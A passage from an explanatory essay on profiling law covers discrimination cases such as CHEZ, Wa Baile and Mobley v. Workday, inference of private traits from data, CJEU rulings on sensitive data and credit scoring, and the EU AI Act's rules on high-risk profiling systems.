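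The difference was central to *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. Anelia Nikolova ran a grocery shop in Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. In 1999 and 2000 the electricity company CHEZ put the district's meters on pylons, six to seven metres above the ground, compared with 1.70 metres elsewhere. Nikolova thought the company was overcharging her, but she could not read her meter to check. CHEZ said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections, which it described as common knowledge, but it offered no evidence of them.

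Although Nikolova is not Roma, the court held that she could rely on the directive because she suffered the same disadvantage as her neighbours, on the same ground.

Whether this was direct discrimination depended on the company's reasons, which the Bulgarian court had to establish. The Court of Justice of the European Union listed facts that pointed towards ethnicity. CHEZ used high meters only in districts known to be mainly Roma, and in other cases it had said that Roma were responsible for most of the tampering. The company also applied the measure to every household, whether or not anyone had tampered with its meter, which suggested that it regarded all residents as potential offenders. If the Bulgarian court presumed discrimination from these facts, CHEZ would have to prove that its reasons had nothing to do with ethnic origin.

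Even if it succeeded, the high meters would still be indirect discrimination unless the company could justify them. The European Court of Justice said in its press summary (2015) that the practice seemed disproportionate even if there had been tampering. CHEZ agreed to lower the meters before the Bulgarian court ruled, according to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v. CEZ Electricity*.

*CHEZ* shows why proxies blur the line between direct and indirect discrimination. A company may choose a district as an apparently neutral criterion because of who lives there. McCrudden, in *The New Architecture of EU Equality Law after CHEZ*, asks whether the judgment changed the meaning of both concepts. The distinction is harder to draw with software. A model may give a postcode a bad score because residents of one ethnic group defaulted more often in the past, even though no employee thought about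 ethnicity. A court that looks for a person's reasons will probably find only indirect discrimination, which the lender can try to justify. The case for direct discrimination is stronger if the court looks at the role ethnicity plays in the score.

The meter case also shows that equality law does not depend on the distinction between profiling and other judgments. CHEZ did not evaluate anyone individually, and its practice did not require a computer. A parcel company whose machines sorted deliveries to Roma districts last could discriminate in the same way without profiling anyone.

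### Ethnic profiling by the police

Police "profiling" usually means that officers choose whom to stop by appearance or origin. Most such stops fall outside the GDPR's definition of profiling because they don't result from automated processing. They are still relevant because the officer judges a person by what he believes about a group.

In *Timishev v. Russia* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, held that a state can never objectively justify a difference in treatment based exclusively or decisively on ethnic origin. Ilya Timishev, a lawyer of Chechen origin, was driving from one Russian region to another in 1999 when police at a checkpoint refused to let him through because their superiors had told them not to admit Chechens. The court found that Russia had violated his freedom of movement in a discriminatory way. It also noted that Russian identity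 papers did not record ethnicity, so the order affected anyone the officers took for a Chechen.

Few police forces issue such an order, and an officer can usually give another reason. In 2015, police in Zurich stopped Mohamed Shee Wa Baile, a Black Swiss citizen, on his way to work. The officer reported that Wa Baile had looked away when he noticed him, according to JURIST's *ECHR finds Switzerland in violation of human rights in racial profiling case* (2024). Wa Baile refused to show his papers, and the authorities fined him 100 francs.

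The European Court of Human Rights' *Police failed to observe non-discrimination principle during identity check* (2024) reports that the court unanimously found three violations of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Swiss courts had not properly examined whether racism played a part in the police check of Wa Baile, the check itself was discriminatory, and he had no effective remedy. This was the first time the court had found an identity check itself discriminatory in an ethnic profiling case, according to International IDEA's *European court upholds complaint of racial profiling by the police* (2024).

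The main advance was in the rules of proof. Verfassungsblog's *The ECtHR Advances the Battle against Racial Profiling* (2024) explains that the judges reversed the burden. Switzerland lacked an adequate system for preventing racial profiling, and international bodies had reported on the problem. Both facts helped create a presumption of discrimination, which the government had to rebut.

Profiling remains difficult to prove in individual cases. In *Seydi and Others v. France* (2025), six men complained about identity checks and only one won. Police had stopped Karim Touil three times within ten days in Besançon in 2011, and the court found no objective justification for this, according to Reuters' *Europe's top rights court rules against France in racial profiling case* (2025). The other five lost, although France's rights ombudsman had found in 2017 that young people perceived as Black or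 Arab were 20 times more likely to face a check. Arab News' *Europe rights court condemns France over racial profiling* (2025) reports both that figure and Touil's award of €3,000. The figure described police checks in general and did not prove what had happened to the other applicants. The argument against judging people by group averages therefore also limits those who make it, since a group average cannot settle an individual complaint either.

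### Rulings on software

The American case *Mobley v. Workday* applies these ideas to automated hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let him pursue claims of disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination.

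Workday argued that it was not the employer. Lin held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it the task of rejecting applicants, and she saw no reason to treat software differently from a human recruiter here. *Norris* had made employers liable for their suppliers' terms, and under Lin's ruling the supplier can also be liable. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020. She had not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

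The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose opinions are not binding, found in February 2025 that Facebook's system for distributing job adverts discriminated by sex. Another well-known example of discrimination is the Dutch tax authority's use of nationality in the childcare benefits scandal.

### Groups that the law does not list

Ana could not win any of these cases unless paying bills late was a proxy for a protected ground. People who pay late are not a protected group, so a lender may judge her by their average. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a general right to be treated as an individual, but discrimination law has never enforced one. Under *Manhart*, pension funds may treat "the flabby and the fit" alike but do not have to, and Kokott accepted group assessment in principle.

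An insurer may be allowed to use a person's age where a recruiter is not. Insurers often charge young drivers more because drivers of their age have more accidents, and this often remains lawful even though nobody can choose their age. The EU's directive on age discrimination covers employment, and Mobley can sue over age in hiring because an American statute protects workers from the age of 40. One explanation for the difference is that age changes naturally, as Kokott remarked. Someone who pays more at 20 can expect to pay less at 40, whereas a woman under the Los Angeles scheme would have paid more throughout her career.

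Some laws define the protected grounds broadly. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names, and Bulgarian law also protects a person's "personal situation". The Bulgarian equality commission relied on that wording in 2012 to decide that CHEZ had discriminated against Nikolova because of where her shop was. But the main EU directives that bind private companies name particular grounds, and having late phone bills is not one of them.

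In *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), the Oxford legal scholar Sandra Wachter proposes extending legal protection to people whom software sorts into groups. Some of these groups are familiar, such as dog owners or gamers, while others are defined by patterns such as mouse movements and have no name. The groups need not correlate with sex or ethnicity, so even the law on indirect discrimination may not cover them. Wachter argues that they still work like characteristics a person cannot change, because people do not know which group they are in, what put them there or when the criteria will shift, and so cannot act to improve their position. In her view, the law should protect these people because they lose control over important goals, such as getting a loan or a job.

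The proposal fits profiling better than the older cases do because it does not depend on a list. The proposal would help Ana if she had no way of knowing that phone bills counted against her. Her claim would be much weaker if the lender published the rule and she could pay on time.

Wachter's reasons for protecting algorithmic groups concern secrecy and instability, and a duty to use stable criteria and disclose them might remove both without any new protected group. Her proposal also leaves out the accumulated disadvantage that gives the traditional grounds their force. A lender that distrusts dog owners is probably an exception, and the next lender may welcome them. Roma families in Bulgaria met the same suspicion in one town after another, and each company that acted on it added to a disadvantage that others had already caused. An algorithmic group would have a comparable claim if many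 lenders or employers bought the same score, because a person rejected by one would then be rejected almost everywhere.

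## Working out a hidden trait is itself an intrusion

In the discrimination cases, from pensions to police checks, somebody acted on a belief about a group, and the judges ruled on the action. Another argument for separate rules on profiling is that working out a hidden trait is itself an intrusion, even if nobody acts on it. Suppose a man has told nobody that he is gay, and a company works it out from his browsing and adds the conclusion to his file. On this argument, he already has a complaint, even though the conclusion is true and nobody has used it.

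The view that working out a hidden trait is an intrusion has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, working out the trait is wrong in itself, like reading someone's diary. In the weak version, it creates a risk, because a company can sell the record, lose it to hackers or hand it to the police. The person cannot guard against any of this without knowing the record exists. Both versions distinguish profiling from a speed camera, which does not work out anything hidden about the driver.

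### What Facebook Likes gave away

People usually keep a fact private by not telling anyone, and the German right to informational self-determination relies on that choice. Inference bypasses that choice, and *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) showed how little data it takes.

The researchers used Facebook Likes, which users click to endorse bands, films, products and other pages. Volunteers supplied their Likes, detailed demographic profiles and psychological test results. According to a course presentation from EPFL, a Swiss university, the sample was 58,466 Americans with an average of 170 Likes each. The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each Like, condensed the columns into fewer patterns, and used regression to link those patterns to each trait. The results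 for traits with two possible values were as follows.

| Groups the model had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| African Americans and Caucasian Americans | 95% |
| Men and women | 93% |
| Gay and straight men | 88% |
| Democrats and Republicans | 85% |
| Christians and Muslims | 82% |
| Lesbian and straight women | 75% |
| Smokers and non-smokers | 73% |
| Drinkers and non-drinkers | 70% |
| Single people and people in a relationship | 67% |
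| Drug users and non-users | 65% |
| People whose parents had separated before they were 21 and people whose parents had not | 60% |

The 88% means that if someone picks one gay man and one straight man at random, the model identifies which is which correctly 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model does much worse at picking gay men out of a crowd. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 men, 50 of them gay, a model this accurate could flag 40 of the gay men, but it would also flag about 190 of the 950 straight men, so fewer than one in five of the flagged men would be gay.

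Personality was harder to predict. *Toward Psychoinformatics*, a review of such research, reports correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 for the five main personality traits. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation between people. Even so, the prediction for openness to experience was nearly as accurate as a standard personality test is at predicting the same person's score on a retake.

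Users could hardly have foreseen which Likes would reveal a trait, so they would not know which to remove if they wanted to hide it. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied mostly on less obvious Likes. One of the best predictors of high intelligence was liking a page about curly fries.

The model could link Likes to sexual orientation only because thousands of volunteers had stated theirs. Once it had learned the link, it could apply it to someone who had never disclosed their orientation. Staying silent no longer protects that person from the inference, and they have no say in whether the volunteers disclose theirs.

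Later studies extended the result to other traits and other kinds of data. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) used Likes and status updates to predict the incomes of 2,623 Americans, which many people are reluctant to share, with a correlation of up to 0.43. *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021) predicted political orientation from faces, which are harder to hide than Likes and can be photographed covertly. Language models can now infer such traits from ordinary text.

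### Sensitive facts at one remove

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of special category data unless an exception applies. If it covered only explicit records of sensitive facts, a company could avoid it by inferring those facts from other data. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed most of that gap in three judgments.

In 2022 the CJEU ruled on a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A man known as OT, who ran such a body, brought the case after the commission found that he had broken the law by not filing a declaration. A partner's name usually shows whether the partner is a man or a woman, so a reader can deduce the person's sexual orientation from information that is not sensitive in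 itself.

Article 9 covers data "revealing" ethnicity or political opinions but data "concerning" health or sex life, which suggests that the second group needs a more direct link between the data and the sensitive fact. The judges rejected that distinction because it would weaken protection for only some sensitive facts. They held that data fall under Article 9 if someone can discover a sensitive fact from them by comparison or deduction. They added that combining the published details made the interference more serious because it could produce a particularly detailed picture of someone's private life.

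The next case concerned Facebook's collection of data about what its users did on other websites and apps. Germany's competition authority had objected to the practice in 2019. In July 2023 the CJEU held that visiting a site may reveal a sensitive fact, even if the user types nothing into it. Article 9's prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct or the company was trying to find it out. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole collection under the prohibition.

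Facebook could not rely on the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" either. The judges held that visiting a site does not make data public, and that clicking a Like button does so only if the user has knowingly chosen to show the click to an unlimited audience. According to the ruling, as reproduced on the EU fundamental rights agency's page *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), such processing is necessary for a company's contract with users only if the company could not provide the main service without it.

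The court lowered the threshold further in a dispute between two German pharmacists, one of whom sold medicines through Amazon under the name Lindenapotheke. Only pharmacies could sell the medicines, but customers did not need a prescription. HÄRTING's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, a law firm's commentary, explains that Advocate General Szpunar had advised the court to ask whether an order allowed conclusions about the customer's health with some certainty. He pointed out that people often buy such medicines to keep at home or for somebody else.

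The judges did not follow him. The CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), states that a name, a delivery address and the details of the medicine are health data even if there is only some probability that the medicine is for the customer. This holds even if the medicine is for someone else. The seller therefore needs the customer's explicit consent.

These judgments support the weak version of the argument. The judges applied the strict rule without requiring that an employer had rejected someone or an insurer had raised a price, and they justified it by the risks of handling such data at all. But the rule applies even if nobody draws an inference. The pharmacist posted the medicine and need not have formed any view of the customer's health, yet under the court's test he still handled health data, because someone could draw that conclusion.

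So the court's line does not match the line between profiling and other automated judgments. It covers a pharmacy that evaluates nobody but not Ana's lender, which evaluates her, because unreliability with money is not on the Article 9 list. The test could also cover much routine record-keeping, since a surname may suggest ethnicity and a meal order may suggest religion. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, a law firm's article on the Lithuanian case, predicted a significant impact on organisations that handle personal data.

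*Are AI Systems Incompatible with Data Privacy?* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) applies the test to Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that lets users attach corrections to posts. X shows a note only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful, so the software places each rater on a scale calculated from their past ratings. In 13 countries, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that this scale matched political positions, although nobody had asked the raters about their politics.

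They also examined the system that suggests accounts to follow. It stores no label such as "conservative", but its numerical profiles of users contained a direction that reproduced their position on the left-right political scale, because political opinion shapes whom people follow and what they click on. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that both systems break the GDPR. They admit that this reading would make a vast family of AI systems unlawful, but say the opposite reading would let companies use people's politics and deny having profiled anyone.

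Their proposed solution is to remove the political direction from the model. When they did so, its suggestions became more politically diverse and no less relevant. However, to find the direction they needed political estimates for a large number of users, which a platform could hardly collect lawfully. They suggest instead training the model so that it cannot predict the politics of public figures and parties, whose positions are well known. That approach aims to prevent the inference itself.

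### When the score counts as the decision

Ana's lender made its own estimate of her default risk. Many lenders instead buy a score from an agency, and this raises the question of which company is responsible for the score.

The case usually called SCHUFA, *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), began when a bank refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA had given it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of its methods, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how much each counted, calling them trade secrets. It also said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

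The judges read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. All sides agreed that SCHUFA was profiling people, and banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges therefore concluded that producing the score was itself a solely automated decision.

Their main reason was that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the borrower would get no explanation of the score. SCHUFA would not have to give one because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

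The SCHUFA ruling moves legal protection closer to the moment of inference, but it does not treat the inference itself as the injury. The score counted as a decision because banks relied heavily on it. If no lender had consulted the score, it would not have affected the woman significantly, and Article 22 would not have applied.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the court went on to define the explanation that people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her ability to pay as too low. The court held that the credit agency must explain, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The agency might comply by telling her how much different data about her would have changed the result. If it claims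 a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs her interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

For Ana, such an explanation might be that she would have got the loan with one late phone bill instead of two. She would then know what to change, but not whether the lender was entitled to judge her by her phone bills at all.

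### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt had taken up that question in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), arguing that the GDPR gives people much more control over the data they supply than over the conclusions organisations draw from that data. Rulings by the EU court had contributed to this gap. In 2014 it held that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not itself personal data. In 2017 it accepted that an examiner's comments on an exam script were personal data, but said the candidate could not use the right of correction to change wrong answers.

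Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new right against high-risk inferences, which are those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. Before using such an inference, an organisation would have to show why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the conclusion is relevant to the purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. The person could later challenge the inference as unreasonable.

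Ana's lender could probably meet these requirements. Late bills are clearly related to repaying a loan, and the lender's records show that people who pay late default more often. A lender that used Likes for curly fries would find it harder to explain why they were an acceptable basis for its decisions, however well they predicted default.

German law already has similar rules for scoring. Under the provision that SCHUFA relied on, the data must be demonstrably relevant, the statistical method must be scientifically recognized, and a score must not be based on addresses alone. But the Wiesbaden court that referred the SCHUFA case to the EU Court of Justice had serious doubts about the provision because it regulates only the use of scores, not how they are produced. A right to reasonable inferences would cover both.

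The proposal would let an organisation make an inference if it had good enough reasons, so it does not treat inference as wrong in itself. Its weak point is the word "acceptable", which courts or regulators would have to define. An advertiser and a patient may disagree about whether purchase records are an acceptable basis for inferring an illness.

### Does an inference violate privacy?

One objection to the strong version is that people constantly infer things about each other. Suppose a woman turns down wine at three dinners in a row and a friend concludes that she is pregnant. Few people would say that he violated her privacy by concluding this, although they might say so if he announced it to the table.

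Judith Jarvis Thomson gave this objection a theoretical basis in *The Right to Privacy* (1975). She argued that nobody has a right that others not know a certain fact, and that people can have rights only against certain ways of finding it out, such as spying, and certain uses of it. In one example, a man keeps a pornographic picture in a wall safe and somebody looks at it with an X-ray device. This violates his right, but someone who learned about the picture by legitimate means would not violate it simply by knowing.

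On Thomson's view, a company that reasons from data it holds lawfully has not yet violated anything. Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson disagree in *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2019). They argue that people who make some facts public may keep a right to privacy over other facts that follow from them, because they give up the right only over what they meant to reveal. A man who lists his favourite bands on Facebook means to share his taste in music. He has not agreed to share his sexual orientation, even if someone can work it out from the list.

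Lauritz Munch reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Privacy Rights and "Naked" Statistical Evidence* (2021). He sees no necessary moral difference between X-raying a safe and predicting its contents from statistics, if both methods give about equally good evidence. So if the X-ray violates the owner's privacy, the prediction can too.

Munch's condition limits the argument. In the invented example above, the company that flags 230 men has only a weak suspicion about each of them, so it has not found out anyone's secret as the X-ray does. The argument becomes stronger as predictions improve, and it works better for facts that already exist, such as an illness, than for forecasts. Ana's 12% risk of default does not expose anything she was keeping to herself, because whether she will default is not yet settled.

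Defenders of the strong version answer the everyday objection by pointing to scale, storage and purpose. The friend at dinner guesses about one woman, but a retailer can make the same guess about every customer at almost no extra cost. The retailer's guess also stays in a database, where other companies can copy it, while the friend will forget his or find out in a few months that he was wrong. Finally, the retailer searched its records in order to sell something, and the friend only noticed the untouched wine by chance.

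Scale and storage make harm more likely and more serious, which supports the weak version, but they do not show that a single inference is wrong in itself. The purpose behind an inference better supports the strong version. If the friend had secretly kept a list of the woman's drinks and pharmacy visits to find out whether she was pregnant, most people would call that prying, even if each observation was innocent. Thomson could agree, since her theory allows rights against certain ways of finding things out. The wrong then lies in investigating someone without a good reason, which a person with a notebook can do just as a computer can.

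The EU court took the opposite view in the Facebook case, holding that the company's aim does not matter. This approach suits a rule about risk, because a record can do the same damage whether a company compiled it deliberately or by accident. It fits badly with the idea that inference is wrong because it is a form of prying.

### Can a belief wrong someone?

A different defence of the strong version holds that beliefs can wrong people even if nobody acts on them. In *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder describe a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months. At a reception, another guest spills wine on his sleeve. When he comes home, his wife smells it, and he sees from her face that she thinks he has started drinking again. He has reason to feel hurt by her belief, whatever she says or does next.

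Critics reply that the wife had good evidence and could not choose what to believe. If anything went wrong, they say, it was that she reached her conclusion too quickly, or showed it. Basu and Schroeder respond that a belief's effect on the person it concerns can change how much evidence it requires. The smell of wine might be enough to justify believing that a stranger had been drinking, but not enough to justify believing it of a husband who has worked hard to stop.

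This view covers a case that privacy rights handle badly. The model exposed no secret about the 190 straight men it flagged, because its conclusion about them was false. If beliefs can wrong people, these men may still have a complaint. But much of the example's force comes from the trust that spouses owe each other, which a bank does not owe its applicants. Software also has no beliefs in the ordinary sense, and if no employee reads the file, perhaps nobody believes anything about the person. To apply the view to profiling, we would have to say that an organisation believes what is in its records, at least when it is ready to act on them.

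### How people react to inferences about themselves

People's reactions can test the claim that they experience inference as an intrusion, though feeling intruded upon does not settle whether they have been wronged. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular users of the chatbot ChatGPT in the United States about this. Each participant uploaded their past conversations to a research tool, which used a language model to infer things they had not stated about matters such as their identity, personality, relationships and goals.

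Participants then rated about twelve inferences each on scales from 1 to 5, for 215 ratings in total. They chose half of the inferences, and the tool added the ones it considered most sensitive among the rest. Participants judged 77% of the inferences accurate, and their average comfort was 3.97. They reported far more interest than distress, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

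People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. The 23 surprising ones had an average comfort of 1.74, against 3.17 for the 12 that people expected. One woman who read that she might be socially isolated did not dispute it, but was shocked that the system could tell. This fits the argument from Facebook Likes, since she was unsettled at having disclosed something without knowing it.

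In 15 cases, participants were uncomfortable with an inference even though it was right, including one about legal records connected with gender identity. In 22 cases, they were uncomfortable with an inference they considered wrong. In one of these, a detail from a job advert that the participant had pasted into the chat was taken as a fact about the participant.

The sample was small, mostly young and very familiar with AI, and people who strongly object to inferences may be less willing to upload their conversations. Participants also saw inferences from the researchers' tool, which may differ from anything ChatGPT holds about them. They could inspect each inference and the messages behind it, while people profiled by companies usually can do neither. The results therefore probably understate how people would feel if they came across a hidden profile by accident.

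Participants cared most about who would use the inferences. Average comfort was 3.75 if the chatbot company used them to improve later conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used them to target ads, and 2.34 if outside tools used them to act on the person's behalf. Many reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the company but had never agreed to deal with the others. On this evidence, the strong version describes a minority of reactions, chiefly to inferences people had not expected. The weak version describes a more common reaction, because each new recipient adds to what can go wrong. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, has already introduced advertising that draws on the content of conversations.

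## The AI Act's fixed rule that profiling is always high-risk

How comfortable the ChatGPT users were with an inference depended on who would use it and for what. Legislators can handle such differences by having somebody weigh each case, or by deciding in advance that certain combinations always count as risky. In the AI Act, the EU's legislators chose the second approach for profiling. An AI system that serves one of the sensitive uses on the Act's list and profiles people is always high-risk, however small its part in the decision.

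### How a tool becomes high-risk

The company that develops an AI system, called the provider in the Act, classifies the system before putting it on the market. It starts with Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and courts and elections. Only the uses named under each area count. One of them is evaluating whether a person is creditworthy, so the list includes software like the program that scored Ana.

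The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system. Adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk category, because the intended purpose stays the same, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

Some tools on the list do very little, so Article 6(3) exempts those that meet any one of four conditions. The examples in the table come from the Commission's draft.

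| Condition | Tool that could be exempt | Feature that would rule out the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Performs a narrow procedural task | Scans visa files, puts the documents into fixed folders and marks duplicates | Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improves the result of finished human work | Flags contradictions in a finished decision | Proposes a substantially different result |
| Detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment | Compares officials' finished benefit checks with earlier ones | Proposes outcomes for live cases |
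| Prepares for an assessment | Gives a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommends a decision in the case |

According to the European Commission, a tool that meets one of these conditions is exempt, and its provider does not also have to show that it is harmless, even though some risk may remain. The exemption frees both the provider and the organisations that use the tool from the high-risk duties. The provider only has to write down its reasoning and enter the tool in an EU database.

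A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption from high-risk status. Suppose Ana's bank buys a tool that sorts the papers in each loan application into folders for payslips, identity documents and phone bills. The tool could be exempt because it only performs a narrow procedural task. If the next version also reads the phone bills and labels Ana an unreliable payer, it evaluates her reliability, which is profiling. The tool is then high-risk even if the loan officer gives the label little weight.

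The profiling rule only removes an exemption for systems listed in Annex III, so it has no effect on other systems. Annex III includes pricing for life and health insurance but not car insurance, so an insurer's AI system that profiles drivers is not high-risk under that list. The same is true of a chatbot that remembers a user's tastes, whether or not that counts as profiling. The GDPR still applies to both.

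High-risk systems are allowed, but the provider has to make sure that they work accurately, assess and reduce their risks, and design them so that people can oversee them.

### Containers, recruiters and age bands

The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR. An AI system is always automated, so the provider only has to determine whether the system uses personal data and whether it is meant to evaluate people. The draft guidelines cover both questions in paragraphs 109 to 112.

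One example is a system that customs authorities use to estimate which goods are likely to break import rules, based on the container number, description of the goods, route, means of transport and method of payment. The European Commission concludes that this is not profiling, because the system assesses consignments and not people. The position of a self-employed importer is less clear. The draft treats sole traders as natural persons, but in a passage on credit scoring it accepts that a system does not evaluate a business owner if it uses only business data.

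In another example, a company uses a tool during recruitment to find hiring decisions that depart from its earlier pattern. The tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who interview applicants. It could meet the condition on detecting patterns, but the European Commission classes it as high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. The rule therefore protects anyone whom a listed system evaluates, not only the applicants.

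The table's tool for comparing benefit checks does similar work but can still be exempt because it does not evaluate the officials. A hiring tool could be built the same way and report, for example, that 12 of 400 rejections did not follow the company's written criteria. If it also rated a recruiter as careless, it would be profiling.

The European Commission agrees with the Article 29 Working Party that whether simply sorting people by age, sex or height counts as profiling depends on the purpose. It adds that an evaluation always includes some prediction, assessment or judgement. A recruitment tool that only reports how many applicants fall into each age band is therefore not profiling them. If the employer uses the bands to guess who will soon retire, that is profiling, and it may also break age discrimination law.

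The provider still has to judge whether its tool evaluates people, but once it accepts that the tool profiles them, it cannot argue that the profile hardly matters.

The guidelines are not law, and the European Commission acknowledges in the general principles chapter of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline. It promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. No final version had appeared by early December.

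### Reasons for a fixed rule

The legislators explained the exemption more fully than the exception for profiling. In recital 53, part of the Act's preamble, they reasoned that an exempt tool does not affect the substance of a decision and so does not affect its outcome. They added only that a system on the list should count as a significant risk if it profiles people. The case for the rule therefore has to come from how the exemption works.

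One reason is that evaluating a person is never just procedural. An official who receives a sorted file still has to form a view of the applicant, but a profile supplies part of that view. The European Commission draws a similar distinction when it refuses to treat scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task. On its reading, most profiling tools would fail all four conditions even without the rule. The rule matters for the few that might meet one, such as the recruitment tool, whose findings a person reviews afterwards.

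Another reason for the fixed rule is that providers classify their own systems and save money if they find an exemption. An inspector cannot tell from the software alone whether a tool materially influences decisions, because that depends on how customers use it. It is easier to check whether the software evaluates people, because the inspector can examine its inputs and outputs. The provider must explain in its written assessment why the tool does not profile anyone. National authorities can request that assessment, demand corrections, and penalise a provider that misclassified its tool to escape the rules.

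The choice between a fixed rule and case-by-case assessment depends on how many profiling tools can seriously affect people, how often providers would wrongly exempt those tools, and how bad a wrong exemption is compared with a needless burden. As an invented example, suppose that 100 tools on the list profile people, and that 90 of them can seriously affect someone while 10 are trivial. If providers judged each case and wrongly exempted a fifth of the serious tools, 18 would avoid the duties. The fixed rule would exempt none, but it would needlessly burden the 10 trivial tools. It is therefore the better choice unless a needless burden is almost twice as bad as a wrong exemption. If only 10 of the 100 tools were serious, case-by-case assessment would wrongly exempt 2, and the fixed rule would needlessly burden 90. A wrong exemption would then have to be more than 45 times as bad as a needless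 burden to justify the rule.

The rule therefore depends on the assumption that trivial profiling is rare within the listed uses. This is plausible, since the legislators chose those uses because mistakes in them can deprive people of a job, a loan or their liberty.

If the assumption proves wrong, the rule will be hard to correct. Article 6 lets the European Commission add or modify conditions for exemption if there is reliable evidence that other listed tools are harmless, as long as overall protection does not fall. But that power covers only the four conditions, and the profiling rule is not one of them, so relaxing it would take new legislation.

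### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) of the Act goes further and bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a criminal offence based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The reason, given in recital 42, is that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, not on behaviour that an AI system predicts from their profile.

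The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give two examples of banned systems. One is a police system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The other rates children's risk of future violence or theft partly by the ratings of their siblings, friends and parents, so a child could come under police monitoring because of a brother's rating. The ban contains no exception for accurate predictions, so the police could not defend either system by showing that it was usually right.

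The word "solely" limits the ban. Police may use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to a crime, for example when officers reasonably suspect someone. The European Commission also accepts that other elements can take a system outside the ban, but they must be real, substantial and meaningful, so that police cannot get round it by adding a token fact to the profile. A system that falls outside the ban for these reasons is high-risk if the police use it or someone uses it on their behalf.

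According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban also does not cover predictions about places, companies or administrative offences. This article does not prohibit a map of streets where burglaries are likely, provided that the map does not profile individuals.

OxRec, an algorithm that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending, probably falls outside the ban too. The people it assesses have usually been convicted already, so the assessment starts from a verifiable fact. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines cited OxRec in a passage on the opportunities that such systems bring. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation has since found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data, broke privacy law and risked discriminating. The Dutch justice ministry told the service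 to adjust OxRec or stop using it.

The principle in recital 42, if read broadly, would apply far beyond policing. Ana's late bills were her own behaviour, but the bank refused her because of a default it had only predicted. The legislators applied the principle only to crime. The Future of Privacy Forum connects it with the presumption of innocence, which gives a reason for that limit, since a bank that refuses a loan does not accuse anyone of an offence.

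Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that no regulator had announced any action under the Act's prohibitions.

### The delay to the high-risk duties

The profiling rule in Article 6(3) will start to apply together with the high-risk duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

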